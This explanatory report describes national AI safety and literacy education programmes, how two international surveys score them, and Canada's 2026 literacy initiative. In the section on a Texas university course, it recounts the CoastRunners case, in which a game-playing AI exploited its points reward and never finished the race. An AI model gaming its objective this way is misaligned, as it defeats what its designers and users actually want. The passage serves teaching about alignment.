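# National AI safety education and awareness programmes: what counts as one and how governments build them

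## What is a national AI safety education programme?

A national AI safety education programme is a course, curriculum or campaign that a national government runs, funds or mandates, and whose stated content includes the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) and how people can reduce them. AI safety is the study and practice of preventing AI systems from causing harm through misuse, malfunction or loss of human control. Programmes range from phone-based courses that take citizens ten minutes a day to training for the specialists who test advanced AI systems for the state.

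Governments more often use a broader term, AI literacy, meaning the knowledge and skills a person needs to understand, use and question AI systems. *The Essentials of AI for Life and Society* (Xu, Procko and colleagues, 2025), which describes a course at the University of Texas at Austin, treats the ability to judge AI's limits and ethical implications as part of literacy. Many official courses spend little time on that ability. Someone can finish an AI literacy course able to write a good instruction for a chatbot without knowing how a fraudster would use the same chatbot. The label alone therefore doesn't show whether a government teaches safety, so it helps to look at what the lessons cover.

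### Three kinds of content

In March 2026 the US Department of Labor launched "Make America AI-Ready", a free seven-day course that workers take by text message. *Make America AI Ready*, by Castleman, Hafferty and colleagues, reprints all seven lessons. Day three is about prompts, the instructions a user types into an AI tool. It compares a vague prompt to ordering "food", which might get you a raw turnip, and a specific one to ordering a medium pepperoni pizza with extra cheese, well done. Learners then compare a vague request to write something about a business with a request for a three-sentence pitch for a landscaping firm, aimed at homeowners in Dallas. In the quiz, a friend complains that AI produced useless junk, and the right answer is that the friend's prompt was probably too vague. The lesson teaches people how to use AI, and the worst outcome it covers is a poor result that can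 be fixed with a better prompt.

A lesson in AI ethics can teach students how discrimination gets into a system whose makers never intended it. The University of Helsinki's *Ethics of AI* is a free online course in seven chapters, with titles such as "Accountability", "Human rights" and "Fairness". One of its lessons, *Discrimination and biases*, opens with word embeddings, which turn words into lists of numbers so that words with similar uses end up close together. It uses an example from Bolukbasi and colleagues, who showed in 2016 that embeddings built from news articles would complete the analogy "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker". The software had picked up the stereotype from the articles without any programmer putting it there. Students don't learn to operate anything in this lesson, but they can start to ask what would make the system fairer. Regulation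 belongs with ethics because the next questions are which uses the law forbids and where an injured person can complain.

The Texas course covers AI safety in the narrower sense in week 13 of 14, under the title "AI Alignment and Existential Threats". Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its designers want, and existential threats are dangers to the survival or future of humanity as a whole. A common example of the alignment problem is a boat-racing video game, CoastRunners. In 2016 researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play it and rewarded the program for points, assuming that points would lead to winning. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets repeatedly. It crashed into other boats, caught fire and never finished the race, but outscored human players by about 20 per cent. The failure came from the designers specifying the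 wrong goal, not from a bad prompt or biased data. More capable systems can pursue a wrong goal more effectively, which makes the problem more worrying as systems improve. A class can then discuss the remedies: testing before release, monitoring in use, and keeping the ability to switch a system off.

Real courses mix these things. The American course is mostly about use, but its learners also read that AI can sound confident when it is wrong, that convincing fake videos exist and that they should not enter passwords into chatbots. The Helsinki lesson on bias counts as AI safety education under the definition above because it covers a risk and how to reduce it, though some safety researchers would classify it differently. The pizza lesson does not count. Programmes usually differ in how much of each they include, and risks tend to come late and get little practice. The Texas schedule puts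 all five homework assignments in the first nine weeks and covers bias, misinformation, workplace effects and alignment in weeks 10 to 13. Students do finish with a project on the ethics of an AI tool they choose.

### How governments came to teach it

Accounts of national AI education programmes usually start with Finland, where the University of Helsinki and Reaktor, a Finnish technology firm, opened Elements of AI, a free online introduction to AI, in 2018. The University of Helsinki's *Finland is challenging the entire world to understand AI* says the first goal was to teach one per cent of Finns, about 54,000 people, what AI is and what opportunities it brings. The course began as a challenge from a university and a company, and became government policy at the end of 2019. Finland was then finishing its EU Council presidency and offered the course free to all EU citizens, with money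 from an economic ministry, as Digital Watch's *Finland offers AI course for free to EU citizens* records. The ethics course followed in November 2020, and this time the state helped design it. The University of Helsinki's *The Ethics of AI online course urges us to consider what technology* lists Finland's Ministry of Finance as a partner, along with the cities of Helsinki, Amsterdam and London.

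A year later, on 23 November 2021, the member states of UNESCO, the United Nations body for education, science and culture, adopted an international standard, the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (published in 2022). One of its principles is "awareness and literacy". Under paragraph 44, governments, civil society, universities, the media and companies should together promote public understanding of AI through open education, digital skills and ethics training. The aim is for people to be able to take "informed decisions about their use of AI systems" and to be protected from undue influence. Paragraph 45 ties that learning to human rights and the environment.

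Later paragraphs turn the principle into tasks for the state. Member states should provide AI literacy education to the public at all levels (paragraph 101), promote awareness programmes that non-technical people can follow (103), and develop AI ethics curricula for every level of education, with online material in local and indigenous languages (106). All of this is voluntary, but it has shaped how outsiders judge governments. *Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026) derives its survey's AI literacy indicator from this principle. The word "safety" does not appear in these three paragraphs. The Recommendation covers safety in a separate principle, which calls for preventing harms and vulnerability to attack and does not mention teaching.

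After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, people with no technical background began using AI directly, at work and at home. Xu and colleagues describe urgent demand across their campus for non-technical teaching, when most existing material was either too technical or too superficial. They had a first version of the course ready by autumn 2023 and opened it to staff as well as students.

AI safety became a subject for heads of government in November 2023, when Britain hosted a summit at Bletchley Park. There, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration warning that the most capable AI models could cause catastrophic harm. Britain also set up an AI Safety Institute, a state body that tests advanced systems, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. The summit focused on research and policy and barely covered classroom teaching,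 but it added a subject to AI education, the possibility that people might lose control of an AI system. This had mostly been a concern of specialists, although official syllabuses had covered bias and privacy for years.

### Who needs to learn what

The general public has the least time and needs the least theory. Citizens should be able to recognise that a voice on the phone may be cloned, check a chatbot's answer before acting on it, and decide which personal details not to give a chatbot. They also need to know something about AI that other people use on them, which learning to write prompts won't teach them. For example, Castleman and colleagues suggest asking learners how a loan applicant could find out whether AI will evaluate the application.

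Pupils need the same knowledge, but schools can build it up over years, starting with the foundations. UNESCO lists these as ordinary literacy and numeracy, coding, media literacy and critical thinking. Children also face a risk that adults largely avoid, because AI may affect how they learn and develop, which is a reason to involve their families. In November 2026 the United Arab Emirates, which is promoting AI in its classrooms, announced a national guide for parents. According to The National's *UAE unveils AI guide for parents to support responsible use* (2026), the guide covers AI's influence on a child's cognitive, social and emotional development.

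Officials buy AI systems, act on their outputs and supervise them, often in decisions about welfare, health or policing. Many safeguards rely on a person to catch the system's mistakes. Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025), in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, argue that an overseer without training, competence or authority may be worse than none, because their presence makes a bad decision look legitimate. They add that overseers often lack clear guidance on when to override a system or how to bring in information it has missed. This is a position paper, and the claim is argued more than measured, but it explains why a general introduction is not enough for officials. They need to learn where a particular system fails and have the authority to overrule it. Finland's ethics course partly addressed this need by using cases from government. The University of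 Helsinki's *Massive open online course Ethics of AI translated in Finnish and Swedish* mentions one on predicting risks to citizens' health and another on algorithms that recommend public services.

Technical specialists design safeguards and look for failures. They need to know how to test a model for dangerous abilities, work out why it behaves as it does, and build protections that withstand a determined attacker. These skills take years of study, and few people have them. In an October 2026 speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the AI Security Institute had over a hundred technical experts (Narayan, 2026).

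Some programmes serve several of these audiences at once. India's government runs cyber security workshops for school and college students, teachers, police, civil servants and the general public, all under one project.

### What governments want from it

Protection from fraud and deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video made with AI) is the easiest aim to explain to voters. When an Indian minister answered questions on deepfakes in parliament in July 2026, the answer mentioned workshops run under a general information security project. According to IANS's *Govt strengthens rules to curb AI deepfakes* (2026), 6,650 workshops had drawn more than 1.137 million participants, an average of about 170 each. Because the project covers information security in general, the total is a poor guide to how many people learned about AI in particular.

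Governments also want citizens to be able to follow public debate. UNESCO gives "effective public participation" as a purpose of AI literacy. *AI misinformation and critical evaluation skills* (Koh, 2026) reports that Singapore opened a year-long national reading initiative in July 2026 to strengthen critical evaluation. As background, it cites a poll in which three in five professionals, managers, executives and technicians were not confident of spotting AI-generated misinformation. Confidence is only a rough measure of ability, and the two in five who were confident may be no better at spotting it.

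Programmes also aim to build the state's own competence by training officials to oversee the AI systems they use and by supplying safety researchers. Narayan argued for this with an example from the Industrial Revolution. Parliament had passed laws to protect children in mills and factories, but they achieved little until 1833, when the government created an inspectorate, at first with four inspectors for thousands of mills. Rules on AI will likewise need people trained to understand the technology well enough to enforce them.

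The remaining aim is faster adoption of AI, and programmes with this aim often cite the largest figures. Phil Smith of Skills England, the government's skills agency, writes that a lack of digital and AI skills is keeping Britain from adding £400 billion to its economy by 2030. *AI Skills Boost* (Smith, 2026) gives a target of training 10 million workers by that year. Government Technology's *Government launches free AI training* reports a wider ambition for Britain to adopt AI faster than any other G7 country. The UK government describes courses, some under 20 minutes long, on using AI to draft text, create content and complete administrative tasks.

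Promoting adoption can conflict with the other aims, as a small example from the American text-message course shows. On the last day, learners read that they should never share medical records, confidential work data or full details of their income with AI tools. Earlier that week, they had read suggestions to paste in a résumé, share their monthly expenses and enter medical symptoms. Castleman and colleagues, who consider the course a useful start overall, attribute the contradiction to the fact that the tools become more useful as they get more information about the user. A teacher whose job is to increase use will therefore tend to encourage more sharing than one whose job is to prevent harm.

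Malaysia's scheme combines AI safety education with the promotion of AI use. From 31 August 2026, Malaysians aged 18 to 30 who complete approved courses on subjects including AI safety will receive a free three-month subscription to a mainstream AI product, according to Yicai's *马来西亚拟推出“全民人工智能计划”* (2026). The first phase is expected to reach about 100,000 people. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim urged the public to embrace the offer and help create an "AI Nation", according to The Star's *Govt to offer free AI subscriptions for 100,000 youths, says PM* (2026).

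Some ministers see no conflict here. Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development, has compared AI with civil aviation, where layers of safeguards and standards give people the confidence to fly (Lee, 2026, *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust*). Eguiluz and colleagues make the same comparison, noting that the odds of a fatal accident were about 1 in 25,000 departures in North America in 1959 and roughly 1 in 29 million in the United States and the EU in recent years. This is a good argument that regulation and adoption can go together, but a much weaker one about education, because passengers came to trust aircraft after engineers, inspectors and regulators made flying safe, not by taking a course.

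Teaching people about AI's risks can also lead some of them to use it less or refuse it for certain purposes. UNESCO's member states allowed for this when they described AI ethics as a basis on which societies can "accept or reject AI technologies". A government with an adoption target has to count these people as failures, even if the course succeeded as safety education.

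## What counts as a programme, and how many countries have one?

By the end of September 2025, researchers for the Global Index on Responsible AI had found a government programme or activity teaching AI literacy in 86 of 135 countries, an official document on the subject in 71, and at least one of the two in 106. The Global Center on AI Governance in South Africa published these figures in the index's 2026 edition. The World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation, published a second survey in November 2026. It covers only 24 countries, but it is more recent and includes questions specifically about safety training.

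You can't tell from either survey how many governments teach people about the dangers of AI, as opposed to how to use it. Both surveys were designed to measure how well prepared states are to govern AI, and education is a small part of that. Under the scoring rules, which both teams have published, a country can often score well without teaching anybody.

### How the World Internet Conference grades 24 countries

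The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) rests on 130 yes-or-no questions about each country. Five of them concern teaching or informing people:

- 1.3.5: does an AI training programme for civil servants exist?
- 6.3.1: do the government or public institutions provide training in AI safety or governance at home?
- 6.3.3: do they publish safety or governance resources, such as manuals or teaching materials?
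- 6.4.3: can the public get official advisories or prevention materials about AI risks?
- 6.4.4: does a national AI literacy, education or skills-training programme exist?

The researchers record the evidence behind each judgment, with its publisher, title, date and web address. A "no" means only that they found nothing in the sources they listed. For 6.4.4 they list the OECD's online database of national AI policies, so they could easily miss a small programme that nobody had entered there. Laws and institutions count if they were in place on 31 August 2026, and events such as public consultations count if they took place between January 2024 and that date.

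The "yes" answers don't add up to a score. The researchers group the questions into 22 indicators and give each country one of five tiers on each indicator, from S at the top to D at the bottom, depending on which combination of "yes" answers it has. They describe Tiers S and A as "relatively stable arrangements". Four of the five teaching questions belong to two indicators, 6.3 and 6.4, with these rules:

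| Tier | 6.3: capacity building and shared resources | 6.4: public participation and AI literacy |
|---|---|---|
| S | Training at home, programmes for other countries, published resources, published tools, and continued updates | Public consultation, a published response to comments, risk advisories, a literacy or skills programme, and a complaints channel |
| A | Everything in Tier S except the updates | Consultation, plus either a published response or a complaints channel |
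| B | Training at home, plus resources, tools or updates | Consultation, plus advisories, a programme or a complaints channel |
| C | Any one of training at home, resources or tools | Any one of consultation, advisories or a programme |
| D | Does not meet the conditions for Tier C | Does not meet the conditions for Tier C |

A country gets Tier C on 6.4 if its government has held no public consultation on AI policy since 2024, even if it runs a large national literacy programme, publishes warnings about deepfakes and has a telephone line for complaints about AI. Every higher tier requires such a consultation. A country that has held one and accepts complaints gets Tier A, even if it has no programme and has never warned the public about anything.

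Tier B is even odder, because every country in it gives its public some information or teaching about AI, while a country in Tier A may give none. A country with a consultation qualifies for Tier A if it also has a complaints channel or a published response, so Tier B contains only countries that combine a consultation with risk advisories or a teaching programme.

These rules have a reasonable defence. Indicator 6.4 is called "Public participation, media oversight, risk communication, AI literacy improvement", with literacy last. A complaints channel may well help someone harmed by an AI system more than a course would. The rules cause problems when people cite a country's tier on 6.4 as evidence about education.

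Indicator 6.3 comes closer to AI safety education, because question 6.3.1 specifies safety or governance and a country needs a "yes" on it to reach Tier B or above. The question doesn't specify who must be trained or how many, so either a half-day seminar for regulators or a compulsory course for every 15-year-old would satisfy it. Tiers S and A also require a government to host, run or fund AI capacity building for other countries. A state that trains its own people thoroughly, publishes good teaching materials and keeps them up to date will stay in Tier B if it does nothing abroad. Poorer governments are likely to find this condition hardest to meet, because they more often receive such help than pay for it.

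Training for civil servants falls under a different indicator, 1.3, on how well the government organises its own oversight of AI, and it counts for little there. A country can reach Tier S without training any civil servants if it has a permanent body or post responsible for AI governance, binding rules on the government's own use of AI, a dedicated budget, a published inspection report and proof that someone acted on the report. Tier C requires a body, a set of rules or a public register of government AI systems, so a government with none of these lands in Tier D even if it trains every civil servant it employs.

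### How the Global Index scores 135 countries

The Global Index uses points instead of the tiers used by the World Internet Conference. More than 160 researchers, reviewers and coordinators took part, and people in each country read sources in the local languages. They looked for evidence from 1 November 2023 to 30 September 2025, and several layers of reviewers checked their answers. Three of the 17 policy indicators are about teaching: AI Literacy, Public Sector Skills Development, and Reskilling and Upskilling Initiatives, which covers job training.

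For each indicator, the researchers look for two kinds of evidence. A framework is an official document that addresses the subject, such as a law, policy, strategy or guideline. A government-led initiative is a programme, project, institution or activity that the national government has designed, funded or mandated. Adeleke and colleagues explain in the index's methodology that a country can earn up to 22 points, with up to 16 for frameworks and up to 6 for initiatives.

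Most of the framework points depend on what kind of document it is. A law, policy, strategy or white paper earns between 10 and 12, depending on its type and on whether it is binding. A guideline earns 7 and a draft earns 1. The document can then earn up to one more point for each of four features:

- it applies across sectors rather than to one
- the government consulted outsiders while writing it
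- it provides for things like a responsible body, a budget and monitoring
- it covers the themes that the index lists for that subject

Guidelines and drafts can't earn the points for consultation or for budgets and monitoring. A document that exempts defence and security loses a tenth of its score.

The researchers then assess each framework's reach. For AI Literacy, a framework has full reach if it covers primary, secondary and tertiary education. If a country's only framework covers just some of these levels, they halve the country's score. For Public Sector Skills Development, full reach means covering both the civil service and the judiciary, and a country whose only framework covers just one of them also gets half the score.

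Each initiative is worth two points, regardless of its size, and at most three initiatives count.

A ministry's guideline encouraging AI literacy at every level of education starts at 7 points and can reach 9. A government that has nothing in writing but runs three national courses earns 6. The guideline scores higher even if no teacher has read it. If it covered only secondary schools, its starting score would be halved to 3.5, less than the 4 points for two running courses. The halving rule probably affects few countries, since almost all the literacy frameworks the researchers found cover all three levels.

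A second framework can raise or lower a country's score. When a country has two, the researchers average their scores and drop the test of reach, because they assume the two complement each other. A strategy worth 10 points that covers only universities counts for 5 by itself. If the country adds a guideline for primary schools worth 7 points, its score rises to 8.5, which seems fair. But if a country whose only framework earns 12 points and covers every level issued the same guideline, and the researchers recorded both, its score would fall to 9.5 even though it had done more.

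Adeleke and colleagues say the 2026 edition aimed partly to give more weight to what governments do, and they raised the number of initiatives that can count from one to three. Documents still account for 16 of the 22 points, and even a guideline earns more than the maximum for programmes. A binding law arguably deserves more points than a course because it may outlast the minister who wrote it, while a course can end when its funding does. A guideline lacks both the binding force and the durability of a law.

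None of this changes a country's overall result much. AI Literacy is one of three policy indicators in its part of the index, policy makes up 60 per cent of that part, and the index has five equally weighted parts. A country that went from zero to full marks on AI Literacy would gain about 4 points out of 100, and the same is true of Public Sector Skills Development. A government's rank on the Global Index is therefore weak evidence of how well it educates people.

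Both surveys can score a country that teaches people to recognise AI fraud below one whose lessons have not started. Suppose one country runs three national courses on recognising AI fraud but has no policy document and has consulted nobody. The World Internet Conference would give it Tier C on indicator 6.4, and the Global Index would give it 6 points out of 22 if the researchers accept the courses as AI literacy. Suppose a second country has consulted the public on an AI bill, opened an inbox for complaints and issued a guideline on AI literacy for all levels of education, but no pupil there has yet had a lesson. It would get Tier A and at least 7 points, although someone who wanted to learn how to protect their savings from a cloned voice would be better off in the first country.

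### How many countries are active

In *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026*, Adams, Adeleke and colleagues (2026) mostly report how many countries have a framework or an initiative, because they thought average scores would be harder to understand and act on. The quirks of the scoring therefore don't affect the index's main results or the figures below.

On AI literacy, 106 of the 135 countries showed some activity, more than on any other subject in the index. Of these, 71 had a framework in force, which leaves 35 with initiatives alone. The published percentages also show that 86 countries had at least one initiative. From these three numbers you can work out the rest:

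- 51 countries had both a framework and an initiative
- 35 had an initiative but no framework
- 20 had a framework but no initiative
- 29 had neither

The better count of countries with a programme is 86. People are most likely to quote 106, but that figure includes the 20 countries where the researchers found a document but no programme.

Governments also seem to act on their literacy frameworks more often than on their other AI policies. Of the 71 countries with a literacy framework, 51 (72 per cent) had at least one initiative to go with it. Across all 17 subjects, Adams and colleagues found evidence of implementation in 55 per cent of the cases where a framework was in force. Teaching is probably one of the easier commitments to carry out. Training courses and workshops were the most common way of putting frameworks on any subject into practice, and 70 countries used them. Only 28 countries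 had set up an independent oversight body.

For training officials, 66 countries had a framework and 78 had an initiative. For job training, 72 had a framework and 77 had an initiative. On children's rights in AI, 55 countries had a framework.

The differences between regions are large. The percentages that Adams and colleagues give for each region correspond to these numbers of countries:

| Region (countries surveyed) | AI literacy: framework | AI literacy: initiative | Public sector skills: framework | Public sector skills: initiative |
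|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe (32) | 25 | 24 | 23 | 23 |
| Asia and Oceania (30) | 19 | 21 | 15 | 23 |
| South and Central America (14) | 7 | 10 | 6 | 9 |
| Middle East (10) | 4 | 5 | 8 | 6 |
| Africa (39) | 14 | 21 | 11 | 11 |
| Caribbean (8) | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Northern America (2) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| World (135) | 71 | 86 | 66 | 78 |

Europe is well ahead on AI literacy frameworks, which 78 per cent of its countries have, compared with 63 per cent in Asia and Oceania and 50 per cent in South and Central America. The three regions are almost level on initiatives, at 75, 70 and 71 per cent respectively. Europe is the only region where more countries have a literacy framework than an initiative. The researchers accepted EU regulations as national frameworks for ten subjects, but AI literacy was not one of them. The 25 European countries with a literacy framework therefore qualified through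 national documents, and the EU's AI Act does not account for Europe's figure.

African governments are more active than a count of documents would suggest. Fourteen of the 39 African countries have a literacy framework, but 21 have an initiative. Only 11 have an initiative to train public servants, a smaller share than in any other region. In Asia and Oceania, 23 of 30 countries have one. Officials who have to catch an AI system's mistakes need that training, so the training gap may matter more than the literacy gap.

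The scoring rules distort the averages that Adams and colleagues report. More countries are active in AI literacy than in any other subject, but its average score, 37 out of 100, is only the third highest, behind job training and transparency. In the Caribbean, for example, half of the countries have a literacy initiative, but the region's average is 13 because only one country has a framework.

The World Internet Conference's results are less detailed. Nearly 40 per cent of its 24 countries reached Tier S or A on indicator 6.4, which must mean nine countries (37.5 per cent), since ten would be almost 42 per cent. Under the rules above, all nine had consulted the public on AI. Any in Tier S also had a literacy or skills programme, but those in Tier A might not. Some of the other 15 countries may have one, because a country with a programme can still be in Tier B or C. The number of countries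 with a programme could therefore be higher or lower than nine. The written findings give no share for indicator 6.3, on safety and governance training, or for 1.3, which includes the training of civil servants. They list neither among the strongest or weakest of the 22 indicators, which suggests that both scored somewhere in the middle.

Income makes a difference, though the evidence is mostly indirect. Of the 24 countries, 13 are high-income, eight are upper-middle-income (including Brazil, China and South Africa), and three are in lower income groups (Egypt, Ethiopia and India). The World Internet Conference found the high-income countries better prepared overall. It singled out international cooperation and capacity building as an area where the upper-middle-income countries need to improve, and that part of the survey contains 6.3 and 6.4. The group of three is too small to support much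 of a conclusion about poor countries, because one government's decision can move a result by 33 percentage points.

Across the whole index, Adams and colleagues give developed countries an average of 55 points out of 100 and developing countries 27. There is evidence of implementation for 66 per cent of frameworks in developed countries and 45 per cent in developing ones. For AI literacy, they compare the two groups on frameworks but not on initiatives. Judging by the regional figures, the gap is probably narrower for running programmes than for writing policies.

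### What the counts leave out

The biggest problem is that a programme can count without covering safety. Question 6.4.4 is about a national "AI literacy, education or skills-training program", so skills training alone is enough. Britain's short courses on drafting text and completing administrative tasks with AI would earn a "yes". So would the American text-message course, even if the Department of Labor removed every warning from it. Neither would clearly count under 6.3.1, which requires training in safety or governance. Reporting each country's answers to 6.3.1 and 6.4.4 side by side would come much closer to counting AI safety education than any tier does.

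In the Global Index, the themes that a literacy framework covers are worth at most one point out of 22, and they don't affect the counts of countries. Two of the documents that Adams and colleagues praise show how much these themes can differ. Kazakhstan's plan for AI in schools and colleges treats AI literacy as a basic skill for teachers as well as pupils. It also makes human oversight part of teaching, requires attention to privacy and prohibits discrimination, especially against learners with special educational needs. A Kyrgyz plan for digital transformation creates a national council for AI development, whose duties include involving schoolchildren and students in learning about AI. Kyrgyz protections for children's data are in a separate law. Both countries have committed on paper to teaching AI, but only the Kazakh plan, as Adams and colleagues describe it, gives schools much idea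 of which risks to deal with.

Loose definitions make this worse. Adams and colleagues cite a study from their own centre, based on interviews with experts in South Africa, that found policymakers and developers of educational technology tend to define AI literacy in broad, generic terms. This leaves overworked teachers, who are often new to the technology, with little guidance. It also helps governments that want to be counted as having a programme, because almost anything involving computers and AI can pass as literacy.

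The World Internet Conference does connect its education questions to particular dangers, linking indicator 6.4 to misinformation and to slow social effects such as changes in employment and education. For catastrophic risks, including loss of control over AI systems, it lists safety research, adversarial testing, deployment controls, independent verification and warnings between countries, but not education. The list is only a selection, and an informed public can't do much directly about a dangerous model in a laboratory. Still, if the experts who worry about loss of control don't look for the subject in public education, their survey is unlikely to show whether anyone teaches it.

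The Global Index also measures AI literacy programmes for adults poorly, because its test of reach recognises only levels of formal education. A course for pensioners can count as an initiative, but a national strategy devoted to adults would not be rated as having full reach, however many people it covered. Job training has a separate indicator, but that leaves out people who have retired. This gap matters because fraud and deepfakes, the dangers governments talk about most, affect people long after they have left school.

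Neither survey accounts for a programme's size. Nigeria's 3 Million Technical Talent programme can earn two points in the Global Index, the same as a project that runs a handful of workshops. Finland set a target for reach when it aimed to teach one per cent of its population about AI. The share of the population that finishes a course would make a better international comparison than the number of governments that offer one.

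A programme's quality doesn't affect whether it counts, either. Adeleke and colleagues state that the index doesn't assess whether the measures it records achieve their aims. The World Internet Conference requires records of actual events for some of its questions, such as those on enforcement and emergency exercises, but for question 6.4.4 a programme only has to exist, and nobody checks whether learners understood what they were taught.

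Both teams depend on what governments publish, so a ministry with a good website will do better than one that trains teachers in person and never writes about it. The choice of countries adds to this bias, because the World Internet Conference considered the availability of public information when it picked its 24, and the Global Index covers the places where its organisers could find suitable researchers. So more countries probably have some sort of AI education than the surveys show. The number with AI safety education must be lower than the number with AI education of any kind, but nobody knows by how much.

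Both assessments also have ties to countries they cover, which may influence the results. The World Internet Conference drew its writing group from Chinese institutions and included China in its assessment. The governments of Canada and Britain helped fund the Global Index, which scores both countries. The published rules are a safeguard, because a critic can look up the evidence for a country and repeat the assessment. The Global Index also makes its country data freely available.

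A claim that depends on a difference of two or three countries deserves some suspicion, because counts can vary even within one report. In the 2026 report of the Global Index, the number of governments with some commitment to responsible AI is 126 in a foreword and 128 in the main text, and the number with an independent oversight body is 28 in one chapter and 29 in another. These discrepancies don't affect the broad picture.

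The figures are also becoming dated. The Global Index stopped collecting evidence at the end of September 2025, too early to include the American text-message course, Singapore's reading initiative or Malaysia's free subscriptions. The World Internet Conference's cut-off was eleven months later, but still before the United Arab Emirates announced its guide for parents in November 2026. The Global Index also cannot be used to measure how quickly AI literacy has spread. Adeleke and colleagues matched 14 of its indicators to the 2024 edition to show changes over time, including Public Sector Skills Development but not AI Literacy.

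Other international surveys don't fill the gap. The Global Index for AI Safety, published in February 2025, compared 40 countries but had no indicator for education. Adeleke and colleagues review several more, including the International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index, which covers "human capital", and the OECD.AI Index, which covers jobs and skills, but both headings are about whether a workforce is ready for AI. The education chapter of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) has a section on teaching around the world, but it covers AI together with computer science, which pupils can study without learning how an AI system might harm someone.

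## How does a government set one up?

A government has to find out what people already know, put somebody in charge, set a budget, decide what learners should be able to do, choose the teachers, find the people who would never sign up, and decide how to judge the result. Canada did most of this during 2026 and published much of the paperwork, so readers can follow the process from start to finish and see what it skipped.

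### Finding out what people know

Canada began with a public consultation. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, the federal industry department, published a summary of the replies, *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026), early in the year. *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (Government of Canada, 2026), which followed in June, reports more than 11,000 submissions and advice from a task force of 28 experts. Adams and colleagues found that 73 of the 135 countries in the Global Index had a national AI policy, but that only 37 had consulted civil society groups while drafting it. In *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, Faveri and Bhasin (2026) compared 74 national strategies and found that 71 supported AI research, but that governments differed widely on whether the public should take part in decisions.

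Most people who respond to a consultation already care about the subject. People who have never used a chatbot are unlikely to respond to one about AI, yet they need a basic course more than most of those who do. *Conditional Endorsement* (Das, Leduc and Guha, 2026), a study of the Canadian strategy, notes the same self-selection problem.

The Canadian government used an international survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne as evidence of what Canadians know. The survey ranked Canada 44th of 47 countries on AI training and literacy. Only 24 per cent of Canadians reported having had any AI training, and fewer than half believed they could use AI tools effectively. The answers are self-reported, so countries where people are more modest about their skills will look worse.

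Das and colleagues show that self-ratings can mislead, using data from the OECD's Survey of Adult Skills. It tests adults in literacy, numeracy and problem-solving, then asks them how well they think they did. Among 10,455 Canadians, men with a bachelor's degree were the most likely to overrate themselves (about 14.6 per cent), and women aged 55 and over with the least schooling were the least likely (5.3 per cent). The survey doesn't cover AI, but a government that relied on self-ratings could easily conclude that confident graduates need no teaching.

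A short test would be a better starting point. People could listen to a cloned voice, or read a chatbot's answer with an error in it, and say what they would do next. Without this baseline, a government risks making its course too easy or too hard, and it won't be able to show later that anybody learned anything.

### Putting somebody in charge

The choice of ministry affects what people learn. In Canada the industry department leads, under Evan Solomon, the minister for AI. The strategy's reasoning is economic: Canadians will benefit from AI if they use it and will use it if they trust it, but low literacy and low trust are "the binding constraints". The government wants the share of businesses using AI to rise from 12 per cent to 60 per cent by 2034. A consumer protection agency or a police force would probably have started with fraud.

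The strategy funds work on risk separately, through the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which will get $50 million (all Canadian sums here are in Canadian dollars) to track emerging risks, do technical research and evaluate AI models. The institute's listed tasks don't include teaching, but asking it to review the syllabus would cost very little and give the course's warnings a better source.

A ministry also needs legal authority over the places where it wants people to be taught. Global News points out that Canada's provinces control school curricula, so the federal government can offer teachers a course but can't add a lesson to the timetable. It gets around this partly by paying non-profit organisations. In July the Government of Canada (2026) announced $30 million for the fifth phase of CanCode, which funds free digital skills training, including AI, for teachers and for children from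 kindergarten up. Global News found little detail on what the AI training would involve in kindergarten, and a government spokesperson did not explain why it should start so early.

### Setting the budget

The Prime Minister of Canada (2026) promised a National AI Literacy Initiative on 4 June as part of the strategy, and Solomon launched it on 9 September. Another minister, Eleanor Olszewski, described it as a $13 million partnership in the launch announcement (Government of Canada, 2026). The announcement doesn't break the money down by year or audience.

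The initiative's funding works out at about $12 for each of the million students and 50,000 schoolteachers it aims to reach, before any spending on the general public. The total funding is less than one per cent of the $2.3 billion federal AI strategy reported in CFJC Today's *New $2.3B federal AI strategy looks to close 'adoption gap'* (2026).

Twelve dollars per learner may be enough for an online course, because once the course is written, each additional learner costs almost nothing. It won't pay for much in-person help, such as someone at a library helping a beginner log in. AI courses also need a lot of revision, which costs money. In 2023 a teacher could reasonably tell people to look for extra fingers in fake photographs, but anyone who still follows that advice will trust many fakes. If a government pays to write a course but not to update it, the course may give people a false sense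 of security.

Funding for schools has also drawn criticism. Actua, a Canadian charity that teaches science and technology to young people, welcomed the CanCode funding but complained that it was lower than in earlier rounds. Actua has an interest in a larger fund, but its argument is fair, because the government wants five times as many businesses to use AI and is spending less than before on preparing children for it.

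### Deciding what learners should be able to do

A competency framework is a published list of what learners should know and be able to do, and course writers work from it. UNESCO published two in 2024, one with 12 competencies for students and one with 15 for teachers, and both treat AI ethics as a separate subject. A ministry can adopt one of these, adapt it or write its own.

The point of a framework is to force people to be specific. "Understands deepfakes" is too vague to teach, but "hangs up and rings back on a known number when a relative phones asking for money" is specific enough to teach and test.

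The Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii), one of three national AI research institutes, provides Canada's three "AI for All" courses. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Government of Canada launches National AI Literacy Initiative* (2026) describes a progression from understanding AI to using it and, for those who want to, building with it. Amii (2026) and Cole's *Minister says Canada's national AI literacy training will go live next month* (2026) give further details.

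| Course | Length | How people get it | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essentials for Students | 3 hours | Online, or through a college or university | Up to 1 million |
| Essentials for Educators | 6 chapters, the first from 21 September 2026 | Online, or through schools and school boards | 50,000 by 2031 |
| Essentials for Canadians | About 90 minutes | Community organisations first, then open access online | No number given |

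Amii scheduled the public course to launch on 4 December 2026. Solomon promised it for "every single Canadian" that month, but the department plans a more gradual release, in which community organisations offer a first version and report back before the course opens to everyone.

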